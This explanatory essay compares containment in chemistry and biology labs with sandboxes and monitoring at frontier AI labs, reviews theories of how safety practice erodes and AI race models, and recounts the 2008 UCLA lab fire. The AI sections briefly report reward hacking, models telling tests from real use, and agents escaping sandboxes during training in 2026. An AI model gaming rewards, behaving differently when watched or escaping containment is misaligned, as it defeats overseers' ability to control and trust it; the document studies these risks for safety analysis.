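# How research organisations trade experimental speed against containment

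## What containment is and what it costs a laboratory

Containment means the physical, technical and administrative measures that keep a hazard inside the place where people study it. Examples include a fume hood in a chemistry department and the sealed suite around a dangerous virus. Frontier AI labs, which train the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), now use a form of containment too, because some of their models could do damage if they reached other people's computers. All these measures require money and staff time, and many slow research down.

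Containment can reduce experimental velocity, which is the number of useful experiments an organisation completes in a given time. This matters a great deal to a university group that needs results to win its next grant, or an AI company that needs them to build its next model. Only useful experiments count. If a spill ruins a week of samples, or a model gets a high score by cheating, someone has to run the experiment again, so a safeguard that prevents either can make up for some of the time it takes. The question is whether organisations that depend on velocity keep up the safeguards that reduce it, especially after a long stretch in which nothing has gone wrong.

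### Containment at the bench

In a chemistry laboratory, the main equipment for containment is the fume hood, a ventilated enclosure that draws vapours away from the person working at it. Goggles, gloves and flame-resistant coats protect against whatever the hood does not catch. Biologists use biosafety cabinets, which filter the air around infectious material. They also grade laboratories by biosafety level, from 1 to 4. Level 1 is for organisms that rarely make healthy adults ill, and level 4 is for agents such as Ebola virus, which staff handle in air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets.

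Since 1984, American laboratories have taken their biosafety practice from one manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. Its fifth edition lists working practices, safety equipment and features of the building as the fundamentals of containment. Safety officers call the equipment next to the hazard a primary barrier and the building around it a secondary barrier. But a good cabinet does little to protect someone who works carelessly in front of it, and the University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual* ranks strict adherence to standard technique as the most important element of containment.

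Containment also requires paperwork. At Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory in California, a biosafety committee must approve the definition of the work, the risk assessment and the controls before research with biological materials goes ahead, and inspectors visit afterwards. These arrangements leave room for judgement. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the current manual from the CDC, the federal public health agency, is advisory. No single document could cover every combination of risk and remedy, so the manual relies on a risk assessment for each protocol, often made by people who want the experiment done.

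### Containment in an AI lab

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two broad stages of training a model. In pre-training, a neural network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it based on its scores.

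A model undergoing reinforcement learning may already be running code and using tools, so it can cause harm before anyone outside the company has heard of it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says that unreleased models also tend to be more capable than public ones, often have access to sensitive systems such as training infrastructure and security controls, and get little outside scrutiny. Companies use models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. OpenAI did so for roughly six months with GPT-4, and Anthropic for at least six weeks with Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that, without systematic testing before internal use, companies will tend to discover safety problems only after something has failed. The paper concedes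 that this is speculative, since outsiders see so little of what happens inside.

In AI research, the counterpart of the fume hood is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company builds its sandboxes. Engineers isolate any workload that runs code written by a model, and they separate riskier workloads from the internet so that one compromised component should not open a path out. By October 2026 the company was ending internet access altogether for frontier models in training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). Labs also guard a model's weights, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards and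 train away its safe behaviour.

Monitoring is the part of containment with no close equivalent in bench science. In the system OpenAI describes, detectors that need little computation inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the word fragment a model reads or writes. They pass doubtful cases to automated investigators, which use more computation to examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The system pages the safety, security and research teams when a breach of a critical security boundary is likely. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

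Reviews before wider use serve the same purpose as a biosafety committee. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group assesses dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and the company's leadership decides whether to deploy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, organises the measures by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse once the public has access. Other companies have made comparable commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies covering evaluations, information security and deployment safeguards. A published policy is weaker evidence of containment than a working sandbox.

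### Four kinds of cost

Some containment is equipment that a laboratory buys or builds once. Fume hoods are an example, as is the "substantial engineering work" that OpenAI reports having put into its research environments. Purchased equipment can still carry a small yearly cost, because it needs upkeep. *BMBL 6 Appendix A*, the American manual's section on biosafety cabinets, requires trained staff to inspect and test each cabinet routinely.

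Other containment adds work to every experiment. Someone has to put on gloves, close the hood and clean up. The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), an American expert committee's study of university chemistry, recommends that researchers write a hazard analysis in the laboratory notebook before each experiment, which is sensible but takes time. The AI equivalent is monitoring overhead, the extra computing power needed to monitor a model. OpenAI puts it at roughly 20% of the compute used for the inference being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights.

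Third, containment makes researchers wait for approval, as biologists do when a committee must approve their work. In August 2026, many research workloads at OpenAI stood idle until engineers had moved each one to an environment that met the new security standard. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual goal is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

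Last, containment can keep a laboratory from running some experiments at all. The National Research Council advises heads of research to work out which kinds of research their institution can do safely with its money and buildings, which implies that it should not do the other kinds. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold in August 2026. If such a run goes ahead later, the laboratory has lost time; if it never does, the laboratory loses whatever the run would have taught it. This is the hardest of the four effects to measure, because laboratories keep records of the experiments they run rather than the ones they forgo.

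Some safeguards take a fixed amount of time, while others add time to every experiment. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 working hours a year. One safeguard takes 100 hours to install and none afterwards. Another takes no time to install but adds one hour to every experiment.

| Experiments completed in a year | Each takes 10 hours | Each takes 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 200 | 1,000 |
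| 100-hour installation, first year | 190 | 950 |
| 100-hour installation, later years | 200 | 1,000 |
| One extra hour per experiment, every year | 182 | 667 |

With ten-hour experiments, the installed safeguard means ten fewer experiments in total, while the one that adds an hour to each experiment means about eighteen fewer every year. The right-hand column shows what happens when the laboratory learns to do its experiments in two hours. Installation still takes away 5% of a single year's output, but the extra hour now takes away a third of all output for as long as the rule lasts. So a per-experiment safeguard that seemed minor when staff adopted it can end up taking away a large share of output because everything else got faster.

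Leaving an installed hood unused recovers none of its purchase price, but a researcher who skips a containment step that adds an hour to an experiment gets that hour back the same day. This makes it plausible, though not certain, that containment erodes first in the steps that add time to each experiment.

OpenAI's 20% overhead is milder than a fixed overhead per experiment, because it stays at 20% however short the experiments become. If computing power is the bottleneck, a lab with a fixed amount of it can do 1/1.2 as much monitored work as it could without the overhead, a loss of about 17%. The loss across the whole company is smaller, since plenty of computing power goes to things other than monitored inference, and OpenAI says the figure varies a lot between workloads.

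The effect of waiting is harder to put in a table. A four-week approval barely slows a group that has five other projects to work on, but it delays every experiment by four weeks if each one needs separate approval and depends on the result of the last.

### How the two settings differ

Most of the long-term evidence on containment comes from wet laboratories, which handle chemicals or living material, and from other hazardous industries. AI labs differ from these settings in several ways that affect how far the evidence applies to them.

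The first is who gets hurt. In chemistry it is usually the person at the bench, as in the 2008 fire at the University of California, Los Angeles, that killed a research assistant. Infectious organisms can spread to people outside, but laboratory staff are still exposed first. An engineer who loosens a sandbox faces no such risk, because the harm falls on strangers or on another company. Bench workers therefore have a personal reason, which AI researchers lack, to keep up precautions. This difference is easy to overstate, because the person in danger at the bench often has little say. Students and junior staff depend on their principal investigator, the senior scientist who runs and answers for the laboratory, and the National Research Council found that this dependence can make them reluctant to raise safety concerns.

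Failures also differ in how visible they are. A fire is obvious, but an infection may take days to show, and a model that has reached a system it should not have reached may leave only log entries, which someone has to collect and read. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it looks. Wet laboratories have a milder version of this problem with near misses. A student may repeat a dangerous procedure for months without learning that it is dangerous, because it happened to work.

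AI models also differ from other laboratory hazards in that they are trained to solve problems. Solvents do not adapt to a fume hood, and microbes evolve, but without such training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which can include reward hacking, where a model gets the score without doing the task as intended. Training may therefore teach a model to get round a restriction that stands between it and a high score. The next model will also be more capable. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that OpenAI had strengthened its sandboxes in the summer of 2026 and paused training again in September after its agents escaped once more. This difference seems the most serious, since AI containment has to keep improving just to give the same protection.

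AI labs can build much more of their containment into shared infrastructure than chemistry labs can. Every chemist must decide each morning to wear goggles, whereas a sandbox that covers all training runs by default works the same however careful or tired an engineer is, and removes the daily temptation to skip it. Containment can still fail if one of the few people who can change the default weakens it for everybody, or if the default leaves some work out. For example, before the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest and did not apply it to every run that used tools.

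Universities and AI companies both face competitive pressure. University scientists race for priority and grants, and according to the National Research Council, some principal investigators may come to see inspections and safety procedures as a barrier to progress and an infringement of academic freedom. AI companies race for customers and investment, on a scale of months. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI also said it would not bill customers for the monitoring.

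### What counts as persistence and as erosion

A safeguard persists if it still covers the work its designers had in mind, and protects as well as it did at first, after the attention that produced it has faded and while keeping it is still a burden. The last condition matters because a safeguard that is no burden to keep is little evidence of how an organisation behaves under pressure.

Erosion is a loss of coverage, strength or use while the hazard remains. Managers can cause it openly, by granting exemptions until they become the normal case, or it can happen without any decision, as when staff gradually stop closing the front of the hood. It includes decoupling, in which an organisation keeps formal rules for outsiders to see but works differently day to day. Dropping a safeguard is not always erosion. A laboratory that replaces a slow manual check with a quick automatic one that catches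 just as much has saved time without weakening containment. It is also not erosion to abandon a precaution after good tests show the hazard to be smaller than people feared, but the quality of the tests matters because an organisation that had merely grown tired of the precaution would offer the same explanation. By this definition, an AI lab's sandbox has eroded if it has stayed the same for a year and now contains a much more capable model.

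Whether people use a safeguard when nobody is checking depends partly on safety culture, the shared habits and beliefs that determine how an organisation treats hazards. The National Research Council describes it as the importance of safety relative to other priorities, and considers a culture strong if safety keeps its importance even when it threatens productivity goals. Safety climate is a narrower term for what staff say in surveys about how seriously their workplace takes safety. Researchers often use the two terms interchangeably, but Alsubaie, Abu-Dawas and colleagues (2026), in *Safety awareness, attitudes, and behaviors among university students in Saudi Arabia*, explain that they should not, because culture is relatively enduring and belongs to the group, while climate is a reading of perceptions at one moment. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive,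 likewise calls a climate survey a snapshot in *Why is organisational culture important?*, and warns that changing a culture can take several years.

That time scale is a problem for anyone judging AI labs, because their strictest containment measures date from the second half of 2026. A few months can show that a company has adopted a safeguard or that the safeguard failed, but not that it lasts. A good climate score wouldn't be enough either, since staff can sincerely believe that their employer takes safety seriously while the monitoring misses half the runs. Unannounced inspections, logs of exemptions and the share of training runs under monitoring would be better evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know particularly little about how developers safeguard AI systems that companies use only internally.

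## Theories of why safety practices erode under pressure

AI labs still have a short track record, so forecasts about them have to rely on theories developed from studies of ferries, aircraft, refineries and schools. Most theorists agree that pressure weakens safeguards, but they disagree about who weakens them, how long it takes and whether it would appear in the paperwork. An observer can check those points.

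### A shortcut that pays whoever takes it

Suppose a researcher can save 2 hours by skipping a precaution, but skipping it carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would set the laboratory back 5,000 hours. The expected loss is 5 hours, so each skipped precaution leaves the laboratory 3 hours worse off on average. But a researcher who bears only a tenth of the loss saves 2 hours and expects to lose half an hour. Any researcher who bears less than 40% of the loss gains time on average by skipping the precaution.

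Experience can make a risky shortcut look safe. If a shortcut saves two hours and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident each time, someone who takes it 500 times has about a 61% chance (0.999 to the power 500) of never having an accident. Most people who do this therefore save 1,000 hours and never see anything go wrong.

Researchers learn very little about the risk of a shortcut from their own clean records. If the risk were 1 in 2,500 per use, the laboratory would break even, and about 82% of researchers would get through 500 uses without an accident. At the true risk of 1 in 1,000, about 61% still would, so a clean record is only about 1.35 times as likely at the tolerable risk as at the bad one. A run without accidents becomes surprising (a chance below 5%) only after roughly 3,000 uses, and one person may never get that far. Ten researchers with 500 uses each will pass that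 total together. The chance that all ten avoid an accident is under 1%, and on average they cause five, which lose the laboratory 25,000 hours while the shortcut saves 10,000. A laboratory could therefore learn from pooled records what no member can learn alone, provided that people report their shortcuts, which they have some reason to hide.

If the precaution took less than half an hour, self-interest would be enough to make the researcher keep taking it. The laboratory could also penalise skipping it. A 1 in 20 chance of being caught and losing 30 hours would exactly cancel the 1.5 hours gained.

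The example crudely assumes that people calculate their gains and losses, and it measures all harm in hours. The one-tenth share is also only an illustration, since a chemist at the bench bears far more of the damage and an engineer who loosens a sandbox bears almost none. If the reasoning is right, people will skip the steps that take them longest and whose failure harms somebody else, and they will skip them less once the steps get quicker. The reasoning would be in doubt if staff dropped quick and slow precautions at the same rate, or if they kept up slow ones for years, unsupervised, purely for the benefit of strangers.

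### Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary

The calculation covers one person and one precaution, whereas Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) deals with whole organisations. Rasmussen, who had spent decades studying industrial accidents at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, pictured daily work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation goes broke, and beyond the second, staff have more work than they can accept. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, and crossing it may cause an accident.

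Inside this space, workers have a lot of freedom in how they do a job, and they constantly try small variations. Rasmussen compares these to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. By themselves, the variations would have no overall direction. But managers push for lower cost, which moves work away from the economic edge, and staff look for easier methods, which moves it away from the workload edge. Both pressures move work towards the boundary where accidents happen, without anyone choosing it.

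Multiple safeguards make the drift harder to see. Hazardous plants usually have several independent defences, so a worker who breaches one sees no effect. Whether the breach is dangerous depends on what people in other departments have done to the other defences, which the worker also cannot see. Rasmussen concludes that layered defences are likely to degenerate systematically over time where cost pressure dominates.

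His main example is the ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the business had made decisions at different times about added equipment, lorry loads, passenger numbers, berths and schedules. Each was trying to be cost-effective in their own area, and none could see the combined effect. On this account, if the particular slip that set off the accident had been prevented, another would eventually have set one off.

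Rasmussen is fairly pessimistic about the usual remedies. If engineers widen the safety margin, people will probably adapt and use it up, as he thinks drivers do with anti-lock brakes. Safety campaigns work against this, but only while they continue. He prefers to make the boundary visible and let staff practise working near it, which he suggests may be safer than a wide margin that decays unpredictably. The same adaptation could occur in AI labs, where a stronger sandbox could encourage engineers to run less-tested models inside it.

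If Rasmussen is right, someone who measured safety margins before any accident would find them shrinking in several departments at once, and shrinking faster when budgets got tighter. Violations that investigators discover after an accident are much weaker evidence for his theory. Rasmussen says that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by doing exactly what the rules require. An investigator will therefore find broken rules after any accident, whether or not safety margins had been shrinking.

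Rasmussen's sample is also a problem, because the court reports he cites, on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, are all about disasters. Organisations that kept their safety margins under the same pressure would not have produced a court report. A workplace whose measured margins held steady through years of cost-cutting, with no continuing safety effort, would be evidence against his theory. Research on high-reliability organisations describes hazardous operations that stay nearly free of error, but their staff work constantly to keep them that way, and Rasmussen would call that effort a counter-pressure.

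### Drift with paperwork and drift without it

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described people deciding to lower a standard several times, in formal meetings, whereas in Rasmussen's account nobody decides to lower it. She based her theory of the normalisation of deviance on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which she reconstructed from an unusually full set of records.

The process starts when engineers notice a sign of danger and formally acknowledge it. They review the evidence, conclude that the risk is acceptable, and record that conclusion. Then the shuttle flies and comes back. By the next review, everyone considers the accepted anomaly normal, so a slightly worse one looks like a small step. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that the engineers did try to fix the fault, and that the shuttle's repeated returns made the fixes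 look successful.

Vaughan argued against the view that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly risked the crew's lives. According to The Field Guide, an online guide to safety research, she found that no one broke any rules and that the decision came from conformity. She told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that behaviour outsiders see as deviant "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation".

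This resembles the researcher who had 500 uses without an incident, except that a committee does the learning. That is probably worse, because the committee records its finding and newcomers inherit it as the standard, whereas a researcher's private habit ends when the researcher leaves.

If the process Vaughan describes has occurred, an organisation's records should show the accepted limit moving after each success. A moved limit is weak evidence by itself, because engineers sometimes discover that the original was too strict. It supports the theory more strongly if they moved it because nothing had gone wrong yet, rather than because of a test. Records of reviewers comparing every anomaly with the original standard would count against the theory for that organisation. So would memos in which managers admitted the danger and went ahead anyway, since they would suggest deliberate gambling,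 an explanation Vaughan rejected.

In 1994 two US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, while a radar aircraft was supposed to be controlling both flights. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, an American army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, blames "practical drift", a process that leaves almost no written record. His publisher, Princeton University Press, defines it as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

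In rough outline, the theory is that planners write a procedure for situations in which separate units must coordinate closely. Most days the units hardly affect one another, so the procedure seems like a nuisance, and each unit replaces it with a local habit that suits its own job. The habit works, and as people repeat it, they come to accept it as legitimate. When a rare situation then forces the units to depend on each other, each expects the others to be following the written procedure, although none of them still does.

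Something similar could happen in a shared chemical store. Two research groups stop labelling their bottles properly because everyone knows their own group's bottles. Neither has a problem until someone from one group has to clean up the other's spill.

Under practical drift, the written rule should stay the same while groups' practices diverge, and the gap should widen the longer the groups go without having to work together. Snook's explanation would fail for groups that rarely met but still followed the common procedure. It would also fail for an accident in which everyone followed the rules and the rules were wrong.

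### Why prevention loses out

None of this explains why managers, who can see the whole organisation, let it happen. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) gives an answer based on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked, in industries from telecommunications to oil.

In their model, output depends on hours worked and on the capability of the process, meaning how much each hour yields. An extra hour of work adds output immediately, while an hour of maintenance, training or redesign adds none that day but raises the yield of later hours. Capability also decays if it isn't maintained.

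Suppose output falls short of target. Managers apply pressure, and staff respond by giving up breaks and working late. When they run out of spare time, they take time from maintenance and training. Capability doesn't fall at first, so output rises and the decision looks good. Repenning and Sterman call this pattern "better before worse". After a delay, machines start breaking down, output drops below target again, and managers apply more pressure, which leaves even less time for prevention. The organisation is then in what they call the capability trap.

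The delay also misleads managers. Suppose a team needs six more productive hours per person per week. Staff find two by cutting breaks and four by skipping maintenance and training. The manager sees six hours of extra output, doesn't see where four of them came from, and overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. When output later falls, the obvious explanation is that staff are slacking again. Staff hide their shortcuts to avoid trouble, and if the manager finds out, the discovery seems to confirm that the staff were the problem.

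The pattern lasts because companies promote the people who rescue failing projects, and these people become the senior managers who decide whom to promote next. The article takes its title from an engineer at a car company who complained that nobody notices a crisis that someone prevented.

Repenning and Sterman also describe two companies that escaped this pattern. In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. A team turned a computer model of the problem into a role-playing game in which staff could play through several years of a plant's operation in a few hours. At plants that adopted the programme, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while costs at 23 comparable plants rose by 7%. BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, used the same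 game. Its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers accepted this because the game had led them to expect it. By the refinery's own figures, the average time between pump failures then rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their former level.

The plants that adopted the programme may have been better run to begin with, so the comparison probably overstates the game's effect. Although the programme succeeded at Du Pont, company-wide job cuts limited how far the team could expand it.

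A more serious difficulty in applying this to containment is that a neglected sandbox or fume hood may cost nothing for years. A neglected pump, by contrast, breaks within months and stops production, so good maintenance eventually pays for itself. Containment safeguards can produce savings to fund more prevention only where they also prevent everyday losses, such as ruined samples. *The Capability Trap* applies the theory to a closer parallel, the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minnesota, because a bridge can also go without proper care for years before anyone is harmed.

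If a laboratory were in the capability trap, its timesheets would show fewer hours of training, drills and maintenance in the weeks before a deadline. Output would rise, and incidents would increase some months later, with managers blaming individuals for them. The theory would be wrong about a laboratory that kept up those hours before every deadline, or one that cut them permanently without anything getting worse. In the second case, the hours were probably wasted.

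### Rules that were never meant to govern the work

Unlike the theorists discussed so far, Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, don't assume that anyone ever intended the safeguard to work. They argue that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them. A university or company without a personnel department or a safety programme looks negligent and may lose money and support, whether or not either does any good. They name safety and pollution among the issues that lead organisations to adopt such programmes.

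A safety rule written for all laboratories will suit some experiments badly, and enforcing it there slows them down. Dropping the rule would lose the organisation its reputation, so managers keep it but decouple it from the work. They delegate to professionals and leave them alone, state goals vaguely, and avoid collecting data on results. They also make inspection ceremonial, because real inspection would record the gap between the rule and the work.

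Outsiders help maintain this decoupling. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies often accept credentials and official categories at face value, because checking them would be a lot of trouble and would suggest bad faith. Meyer and Rowan don't consider decoupling fraudulent. People who protect the official picture often also work hard informally to make things turn out well. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupling is good or bad overall.

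Gaps between formal structure and daily practice should be most common where outsiders find the product hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan list research and development units as an example, alongside schools and government bureaucracies. They also expect organisations in one industry to have similar formal structures but quite different daily practice. The twelve AI companies with published safety policies do have similar policies. But they would also have similar policies if they had all copied one that worked, so only evidence about their daily practice could distinguish the two explanations.

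Rasmussen and Snook expect the gap between rule and practice to start small and grow, whereas Meyer and Rowan would expect it from the day the rule comes into force. An inspector could test which is right by visiting a laboratory a month after it adopted a new rule and again three years later. The strongest evidence against Meyer and Rowan would be an organisation with hard-to-judge output that kept detailed records of its own failures, invited surprise inspections and changed its work as a result, without anyone outside insisting on it.

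### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

Competition appears in these theories mainly as a source of pressure on costs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the competitors themselves mathematically. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI, and any of them can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

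The model assumes that teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and if that exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. More teams and more enmity *e* both lower safety. A larger *µ* raises it, because the race then depends more on skill and cutting corners gains less.

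When all the teams know each other's capabilities, only the best team's lead *Δ* over the second matters. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety *Δ* below the leader's. That isn't worth the risk as long as the leader's safety is no higher than *Δ*/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety at *Δ*/*e*, or at full safety if its lead is large enough, so a winner with a narrow lead is dangerous.

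In the remaining case each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take the bigger risks. The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 2, which makes the capability scale twice as long as the safety scale:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
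| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster in every row, and halving the enmity lowers it a lot. But if skill matters enough and teams know only their own capability, extra teams reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

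Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, more information never reduces the danger and usually increases it. In 2013 they thought real teams were close to having no information, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies that sell their models to the public now reveal much more about their progress.

The model has some large gaps when applied to containment. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality a laboratory in last place can have a leak. Each team chooses its level of safety once, so it cannot learn from a near miss. Each team also acts as one person, which leaves out everything that Rasmussen and Snook describe. The model does clearly predict that precautions should weaken when a new competitor enters or the leader's advantage narrows. Evidence that labs kept their containment constant or tightened it while rivals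 were catching up would count against the model, unless a new law or a recent accident explained their behaviour.

### How later models change the result

Later modellers let the race run over many rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams that follow precautions lose some of their payoff each round and move more slowly than teams that ignore them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same game, and the chance of a setback or disaster rises with the number of times the winner has skipped its precautions. This is closer to laboratory work than a single choice of *s*, because the danger builds up from many small omissions, each of which brings an immediate gain.

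Repeated play can also reverse the conclusion that information makes a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team can use knowledge of capabilities only to work out how much safety to give up. Firms that watch each other over time can also use it to check that a rival is still holding back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Endless racing can be sustained when that risk is low, but not when it is high. The firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when their capabilities are hidden.

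*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals see a firm's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag. If that lag were as long as GPT-4's, a firm could break an agreement to slow down and go unnoticed for about six months.

Other authors doubt that racing is in a racer's interest. People who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing increases the risk of catastrophe, makes opponents more likely to race, and may bring a smaller prize than its supporters expect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to choose a moratorium. In its model the loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, so *W* plays the same role as enmity in the older model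 by Armstrong and colleagues. That model also allows self-interest to produce safety, since teams choose full safety whenever no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and *µ* is at least *en*.

If enmity is the problem, sharing the prize should help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the original model by having firms promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Losing would then hurt less, which has much the same effect as lowering enmity, *e*.

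*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* identifies three obstacles to slowing down: competition with other labs, a preference for earlier rewards, and the fact that much of the harm from a disaster falls on others. A lab with no competitors would still face the last two, like a researcher who saves two hours by hurrying and bears only a tenth of the resulting damage.

These models also tend to predict one best policy for everyone in the same position, and people don't seem to behave that way. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with leading language models in such a race. In its two-player version, a player gains more from unsafe development in every round, whatever the other player does, and the drawback comes only later, as a growing risk of a setback. The language models chose extreme strategies, while the human players' strategies varied more. That makes an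 equilibrium an unreliable guide to what any particular company will do, even if the model has the incentives right.

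## Accident investigations and how long the reforms lasted

A serious accident produces inspection reports, sworn interviews, fines and dated promises. Years later, a reader can use them to compare what an organisation promised with what it still does. Four American cases allow at least a rough comparison. They concern post-accident reform, meaning rules, staff or equipment that an organisation adds because of an accident.

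### The fire at UCLA

Sheharbano "Sheri" Sangji, who was 23, started work as a research assistant in Patrick Harran's chemistry laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, on 13 October 2008. On 29 December she was drawing tert-butyllithium, a liquid that ignites in air, into a plastic syringe when the plunger came out. The liquid caught fire, and so did her clothes. She was not wearing a lab coat. She died of her burns 18 days later. Kemsley (2009), in *Learning From UCLA*, reconstructed the experiment from Sangji's notebook and official records. Sangji was making three times as much product as in October, and she was using a 1.5-inch needle, although the supplier's bulletin recommends one at least a foot long.

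UCLA's safety office had inspected the laboratory on 30 October, two months before the fire. The inspector found researchers without protective equipment and too much flammable solvent outside the storage cabinets. On 5 November he asked Harran for a meeting about the findings. Harran asked whether the meeting could wait until his group left its overcrowded temporary rooms, and the inspector agreed. The group moved in early January, after the fire.

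Neither man's conduct was unusual at UCLA. The manager in charge of laboratory inspections told Baudendistel (2009), whose *Investigation Report* set out the state's criminal inquiry, that inspection findings were basically recommendations. If a professor ignored one, the inspector came back and wrote another report. James Gibson, the safety office's director, said inspectors could close a laboratory over a serious problem, but he could not recall anyone doing so.

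Baudendistel also found two earlier warnings at UCLA, unreported fires or explosions that had injured researchers who weren't wearing lab coats. In one, in November 2007, burning ethanol put a graduate student in hospital for a week. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Serious lab accident at UCLA in 2007 was not reported*, the state learned of it only when an investigator went through UCLA's records after Sangji's death.

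Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety regulator, fined UCLA $31,875 over the fatal fire. It investigated because Sangji was an employee, and might not have if she had been a graduate student doing the same experiment.

### How the reforms became compulsory

UCLA's chancellor set up a campus-wide safety committee in January 2009 and promised sweeping changes. Cal/OSHA reviewed the laboratories that August and concluded that UCLA had not put its policies on protective clothing and training into practice. In February 2010 it issued about $68,000 in new fines, which UCLA disputed. Nearly two months after those fines, and some fifteen months after Sangji's death, the chemistry department made flame-resistant coats compulsory at all times (Beck, 2012, *Tragedy at UCLA followed by requirements for protective gear*). The timing suggests that the second round of enforcement contributed to the reforms,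 although UCLA had already doubled its inspections by then.

In December 2011 the Los Angeles district attorney charged Harran and the university's governing board, the Regents, with felonies. It was apparently the first American criminal case over an accident in an academic laboratory. The Regents settled in July 2012. Under their *Prosecution Enforcement Agreement* with the district attorney, they accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory and endowed a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name. For four years, all ten University of California campuses had to train everyone in their chemistry and biochemistry laboratories, supply protective equipment free, and write a standard operating procedure for each of a long list of hazardous chemicals.

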